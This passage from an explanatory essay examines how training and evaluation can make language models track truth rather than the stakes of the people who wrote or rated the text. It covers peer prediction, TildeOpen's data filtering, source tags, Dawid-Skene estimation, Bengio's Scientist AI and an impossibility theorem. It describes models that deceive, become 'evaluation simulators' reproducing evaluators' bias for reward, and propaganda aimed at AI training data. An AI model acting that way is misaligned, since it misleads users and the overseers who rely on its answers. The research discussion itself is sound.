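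Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of subjective labels, using five kinds of language model and simulated cheats. It worked well against cheats who copied a chatbot or answered at random on some questions. It is less reliable if workers use a different chatbot from the platform's, or combine its answers with their own, for example by saying "yes" whenever they or the chatbot would. They conclude that catching every kind of cheating may require checking many answers against the truth.

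The same correction would work for the shareholders. If the platform compared ratings only between products from the same company, their score would fall to zero. But the platform would have to know that their interest depended on the company's name. It rarely knows this when strangers write the reviews, and raters may share several interests at once.

Collusion is also an open problem when the raters are language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without a stronger model to judge them. Its theorems cover a model that deceives alone, but models trained on similar text could easily share the same errors.

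A platform that can check a few answers may do better to rely on those checks than on peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compared many peer-prediction rules with a simpler one, which checks a rater against a trusted evaluator with some probability and otherwise pays her regardless of her answer. The simpler rule gave stronger incentives and needed fewer checks. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful, but they had also assumed that raters can't collude.

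In the earlier example, suppose an expert checks 2 per cent of the answers and the platform pays a bonus for each checked answer that is right. An honest rater is right 89 per cent of the time, and a rater who always says "yes" is right half the time. To outweigh the shop's 5 cents, the bonus has to be about $6.50, which costs the platform roughly 11 cents per question on average. That is more than peer prediction would cost if everyone were honest, but the bonus works just as well when all the other raters have taken the shop's money.

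The expert must have no stake in the outcome, and the question must have an answer she can find. Questions about preference often have no such answer. If most raters like flattery, a rater who chooses the flattering reply is reporting her taste truthfully, and a rule that pays for agreement or honesty will reward her.

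## Training a model to explain statements instead of repeating them

Payment schemes cannot change text that people have already written, but a developer can remove the text she distrusts, tell the model where each text came from, or train the model to work out why somebody wrote it.

### Removing a subject from one language

TildeOpen is an open language model for 34 European languages, made by the Latvian company Tilde. *TildeOpen LLM* explains that the developers first tried to keep out Russian state propaganda by filtering web addresses. In every language, they dropped sites on public and custom blacklists, including outlets under EU sanctions and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They regard obeying the sanctions as a legal duty, not an editorial choice. The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Blacklists miss propaganda that other sites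 have copied, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese official wording.

The developers therefore also filtered the Russian text by subject. They sorted the documents into 200 groups with latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5 per cent of the Russian documents and left 77.5 billion Russian tokens in the training data.

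Their reason is that most Russian text is written under laws that restrict what people can say. Since March 2022, anyone in Russia who publicly opposes the war in Ukraine has risked up to 15 years in prison, and the rules on "LGBT propaganda" similarly silence people. Text on these subjects therefore reflects what the state permits and would look much the same whatever the facts were.

A developer who deletes every document on a subject, rather than only the offensive ones, avoids choosing the model's conclusion about it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 Russian documents about the war support it and 100 criticise it. If she deletes only the 900, the model will learn that Russian speakers unanimously oppose the war. Deleting all 1,000 prevents this, but the model then learns nothing about the war from Russian text. She also loses the 100 critical documents, some of which may come from Russians writing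 abroad, and any report in which a state newspaper admits a defeat. Such admissions would have been among the best evidence in the collection because they go against the newspaper's interest.

Tilde's developers acknowledge that their filter may have removed social and cultural nuance, for example from forums. They did not train a second model without the filter because it would have cost too much. They also have not tested TildeOpen for political bias, and they note that suitable tests don't exist for most of its languages. So nobody knows whether the filter made the model's answers more accurate, and the developers warn that the model may still repeat Russian propaganda.

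People who filter data have interests too. The European Union helped to fund TildeOpen, partly through Latvia's national recovery plan, and both the EU and Latvia oppose Russia's war. The funding notice says that the views in the paper are the authors' own, and their account of Russian law may be right. But an interest can affect where people look for bias. The subject filter covered only Russian, and the developers argue that their other languages come from places where people can express a range of views. Yet by Li and colleagues' count, state-controlled outlets supply nearly 7 per cent of web pages in Latin-script Serbian, and Serbian is one of TildeOpen's languages. Outsiders could better judge the decision to filter only Russian if Tilde published the 200 groups and a sample of what it deleted.

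### Telling the model where a text came from

A developer who labels text can keep all of it. She might start every document with the name of its source and hope that the model learns which sources to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tests whether ordinary training can teach a model to do this.

The dataset covered 4,000 famous people, each given a meaningless alias such as "xyz". Each person had six questions and answers, on matters such as occupation and nationality, that used only the alias. The dataset also included definitions that linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers about "xyz" described a queen. Definitions with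 the unreliable tag always named the wrong person.

The researchers trained Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these definitions and answers. They then trained it on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without questions or answers. They asked it about the new aliases and marked its answers as if all the new definitions were true. Over 20 runs, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant.

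The second round of training did not reward the model for making this distinction. The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it relied on one kind more when it answered questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the earlier training had changed how the model learned from later text.

| Change to the experiment | Result |
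|---|---|
| Each tag is right half the time | The tag makes no difference |
| The reliable tag is right 95% of the time and the other 5% | The tag matters more than whether a definition fits the answers |
| Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters | Hardly any effect |
| Many more examples in each training step | The effect weakens and eventually disappears |
| The name comes before the alias in each definition | No effect when the model has to name the person |

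The second row shows that when a source was nearly always right, the model absorbed its occasional false definitions more than the true ones from the other source. This should worry developers, because an outlet that reports accurately on sport and weather could get a model to absorb its false claims about politics.

The model also had no measure of reliability except agreement with the rest of its training data. If one government's outlets supply most of the text about its leaders, those outlets' articles will agree with most of the training data on the subject. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could come to treat popular conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings as reliable for the same reason.

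Labelling a claim as false may not stop a model from absorbing it. In one variation, the researchers replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model did better with the "is" definitions when asked to name the person behind an alias, but not when asked about the person's attributes, such as nationality. In the main experiment, the false definitions made the model's answers slightly worse than no definition at all, even though it had seen correct answers about the same aliases. The researchers think the model linked each alias with the wrong name just because the two appeared next to each other.

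These were small models trained on artificial data, and some of the results are puzzling. In one test, the model relied even more on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers could not explain why. They found signs that training had made the reliable definitions and their answers push the model's weights in similar directions, but they don't claim to have proved that this is the cause.

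Later work has tried labels on real text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put each page's web address before its text for most of the training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on standard tests as one trained without addresses on 50% more text, but those tests don't show whether it discounted authors with a stake in what they wrote. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein studied how models weigh conflicting web pages. They found that models mostly favoured the page most relevant to the question and largely ignored signs of quality that matter to people, such as scientific references.

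### Working out who is reliable from how they disagree

The weakness of a label is that the model has to learn on its own what the label implies. When several people answer the same questions, statisticians can estimate this directly, using a method Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their example was five anaesthetists who had judged whether 45 patients were fit for an anaesthetic. Nobody knew the right answers, and the anaesthetists often disagreed.

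The method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, so it can describe a seller who is almost always right about sound cars and almost always wrong about wrecks. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference. The method has four steps.

1. Guess the true answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate how often she gives each answer when a given answer is true. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
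3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth for every question.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If k is a possible true answer, the formula is

P(k | all the answers) ∝ P(k) × P(rater 1's answer | k) × P(rater 2's answer | k) × …

Suppose three mechanics and four sellers, with the error rates from the earlier car example, each inspect the same large collection of cars, half of which have been in a crash. A majority vote wrongly labels 62 per cent of the crashed cars as uncrashed, because the sellers outnumber the mechanics. The table shows how the estimates improve from there. Its last column is for a car that all three mechanics say has crashed and all four sellers say has not.

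| Stage | Mechanic says "no crash" (uncrashed / crashed cars) | Seller says "no crash" (uncrashed / crashed cars) | Chance that the disputed car never crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After comparison with the majority vote | 61% / 2% | 95% / 67% | 53% |
| One round later | 67% / 2% | 94% / 78% | 18% |
| When the figures settle | 90% / 10% | 95% / 85% | 0.2% |

The method identified the sellers without labels because the mechanics' answers vary together from car to car, as they would if they reflected something real about the car, while the sellers say nearly the same thing about every car.

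The calculation assumes that the raters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. If the four sellers agree in advance what to say about each car, their answers will match perfectly, and the best fit to the data will treat their shared story as the truth and the three mechanics as careless. The data also fit equally well whether most raters are right or everybody's answers are reversed, so starting from the majority vote means assuming that most raters are right.

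Dawid and Skene's method also needs several people to answer the same clearly defined question, and few authors on the web do. Applying their idea to a whole corpus would require a model that could recognise when two texts make the same claim and identify causes of error other than each author's fixed error rate.

### Storing the fact that somebody said it

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed such a model, mainly to make AI safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained to imitate or please people may pick up their goals and their habit of deceiving each other. It proposes a "Scientist AI", which would form theories to explain its data and use them to give each answer a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a Scientist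 AI should treat text.

Before training, a program would turn every source into statements that are definitely true or false. It would store most of them as communication acts, recording who made each statement, where and when. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements would count as observed facts. The table is based on examples in the paper.

| Original text | What the program stores | What remains to be inferred |
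|---|---|---|
| A Flat Earth Society page says that the Earth is accelerating upward | The page said this in 2025 | Whether the Earth is accelerating upward |
| "Hello!" | Yoshua said "Hello!" | Nothing about the truth of a greeting |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua said this | Whether he prefers red |
| The output of a program | The output | Nothing, if the record is correct |

Two components would then learn together. The Explainer suggests hidden statements that might explain what somebody said, and the Predictor gives each a probability. Whenever A said x, the Explainer must suggest "x is true". It may add other explanations, such as that A earns a commission or never checked. Training rewards probabilities that are consistent with each other and explain all the records. A user could later ask whether a car has crashed, separately from what its seller would say.

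A made-up example shows how the extra explanations change a model's conclusions. Ten reviewers praise a kettle that is equally likely to be good or bad. Independent reviewers would each praise a good kettle 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. If payment were impossible, ten favourable reviews would mean the kettle was almost certainly good. Suppose instead there was a 10 per cent chance that the maker had paid all ten for praise. Given the reviews, the chance that the kettle is good is then only 81 per cent, and the chance of payment rises to 39 per cent. If the reviews also share an odd sentence, and the model therefore treats payment as certain, the chance that the kettle is good falls back to 50 per cent. A model that only predicts words would learn to praise the kettle in all three cases.

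The framework also has a variable for which statement entered the dataset at each point, so in principle it could represent a company that circulates only the trials that suit it. Like any selection model, it would still need evidence of how the company chooses which trials to circulate.

A model that looks for motives can also infer ones that people don't have. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a football referee who wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes. When they correctly report that a player is onside, he rules the goal offside. He is honest, because he says what he believes, but his mistake about their motives leads him to reject a true report.

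### What the proposal takes for granted

The 2026 paper gives requirements for the program that sorts statements from facts, but no completed algorithm. Bengio and colleagues also report no experiments with a working system. Their claims about accuracy assume enough data and computing power, and they do not establish how close a real system would come to that accuracy.

Sorting records into facts and communication acts can be difficult. Before monitoring was automated, Chinese cities' air quality readings were direct measurements, but many were too low. If the program stored such a reading as a fact, nothing would lead the model to infer a motive behind it. Bengio and colleagues propose that the program treat records as communication acts when in doubt, so it might store "the city reported 90" instead of "the level was 90". Someone must still decide which instruments to trust, which puts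 them in a similar position to Tilde's developers.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has chosen the data to make the finished model cause a particular effect. They think this would be hard, especially once every claim carries its source, and they exclude such attacks from their analysis. Yet the leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, if genuine, describe an attempt to influence AI systems through the text they collect. Attaching a source to each claim would help less against a propagandist who publishes under thousands of invented names than against one whose sites the model can recognise.

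The most important assumption is that facts will usually be the best explanations of what people say. A reasonable argument for this is that a single fact, such as a compound's toxicity, can account for thousands of statements by chemists, doctors and journalists who have never met. Facts must also be consistent with one another, even though different people's statements can conflict. A theory that includes the fact is therefore shorter than one that treats each statement as a separate habit of its author.

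But a motive can be just as simple an explanation. One instruction from Beijing explains the wording of thousands of newspaper articles, whatever happened. The model should prefer the instruction as its explanation and remain unsure whether the articles' claim is true. The assumption is most likely to fail when a motive is widespread and leaves no trace, because the model may attribute a pattern to the facts when the motive produced it.

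Bengio and colleagues accept that this premise needs testing. They suggest asking a model about a claim both as a fact and as something a source might say, and checking whether its answers stay consistent when the question is paraphrased or translated. The commercial chatbots that praised China's leaders more in Chinese than in English would do poorly on the translation test. Passing that test would be weaker evidence than failing it, since a model can repeat the same mistake in every language.

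### A model that predicts what people would say

The main objection to the proposal is that the hidden variable called "x is true" may not track whether x is true. The data consist largely of things people said, so a model that learned only what a well-informed person would say would fit the data at least as well as one that learned the facts. The rule "say what the labeller believes" in Astral Codex Ten's example is similar.

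Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). A model may have worked out something its developers can't observe. The developers want the model to report it, but they can reward only the answers they think are right.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a variable's meaning depends on everything it has to explain. "The compound is toxic" must fit with laboratory measurements, translations of the claim, statements that contradict it and whatever follows from it. If the model gave the words a different, hidden meaning, it would need extra machinery to keep these connections intact, and training favours shorter explanations. The model must also write its explanations in ordinary language, and the probabilities it assigns to each step affect the answer. An argument that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would break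 the consistency that training rewards.

The strength of this reply depends on the measurements. "What informed people would say" also stays consistent under translation, and informed people also avoid contradicting themselves. On a subject where the corpus contains only statements, there may be no way to tell the two meanings apart. Bengio and colleagues concede that they have not fully solved the problem, since a model could hold beliefs that it cannot express in words. They argue that their safety guarantee does not need a full solution, but that guarantee concerns coordinated, dangerous errors. A model could be harmless in their sense and still repeat what a whole industry wrongly claims.

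### What the impossibility result proves

Friedl and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically. A system answers questions about an environment, and an evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. A system is honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. It is robustly capable if it gets as much reward as possible under every change in its environment. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe.

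What the training can achieve depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes.

| The evaluator's mistakes | What training produces |
|---|---|
| Random, so that nobody can predict them | Honesty may still pay best |
| Learnable, and present during training | Every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator |
| None during training, but some in other situations | Possibly an honest system, possibly an evaluation simulator |

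The first two rows differ much as noise differs from interest-driven bias. If an evaluator always approves of claims that help her employer, a model can learn to predict her mistakes, and it gets more reward for reproducing her bias than for accurate answers.

The last row is the impossibility theorem. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether programs are correct, and all their labels are right. Later the model sees a program with a flaw too subtle for any of the engineers to notice. A model that reports whether the program works and a model that predicts what the engineers would conclude would have earned the same rewards throughout training, but they now give different answers. If the training method gives no advantage to either when both did equally well, it may produce either one.

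The theorem shows that perfect feedback on a limited set of situations can't guarantee an honest system. Despite the paper's title, it does not show that honest systems are impossible, or even unlikely. It covers only methods that judge a system by its behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by examining a model's internal workings.

The mathematics also simplifies the problem. The developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables, and the system is never wrong about what it directly observes. Each question is about the value of one variable, and the system replies with its best guess, without a probability. The evaluator has a correct picture of the world and errs only because she can't see everything, an assumption Friedl and colleagues call too optimistic. The result about learnable mistakes also requires that an answer affect only the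 reward, and it holds for almost all environments of this kind. Relaxing some of these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to achieve, since a real evaluator may have false beliefs as well as a limited view.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to systems like the Scientist AI. Francis Rhys Ward worked on both their paper and the 2026 proposal. The proposal tries to avoid the theorem's central condition. Its training has a single best solution, fixed by the data and a prior preference for shorter theories, so it is not indifferent between systems in the way the theorem requires. But that solution only fixes a probability for each sentence. Whether "x is true" refers to the fact or to what people would say about it still depends on the assumption that facts explain the data more economically.

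Independent measurements could lead a model to explain statements instead of repeating them, as China's air pollution records illustrate. While cities reported their own readings, "the air is clean" and "the city says the air is clean" fitted the official record equally well. Automated monitors later produced readings that only the first statement has to match. Training on both sets of records would favor a model that distinguishes the two statements, and the model could use what it learned about how cities reported to correct the older figures. Training on the cities' announcements alone would not favor this distinction, even if developers had carefully recorded which official made each one.
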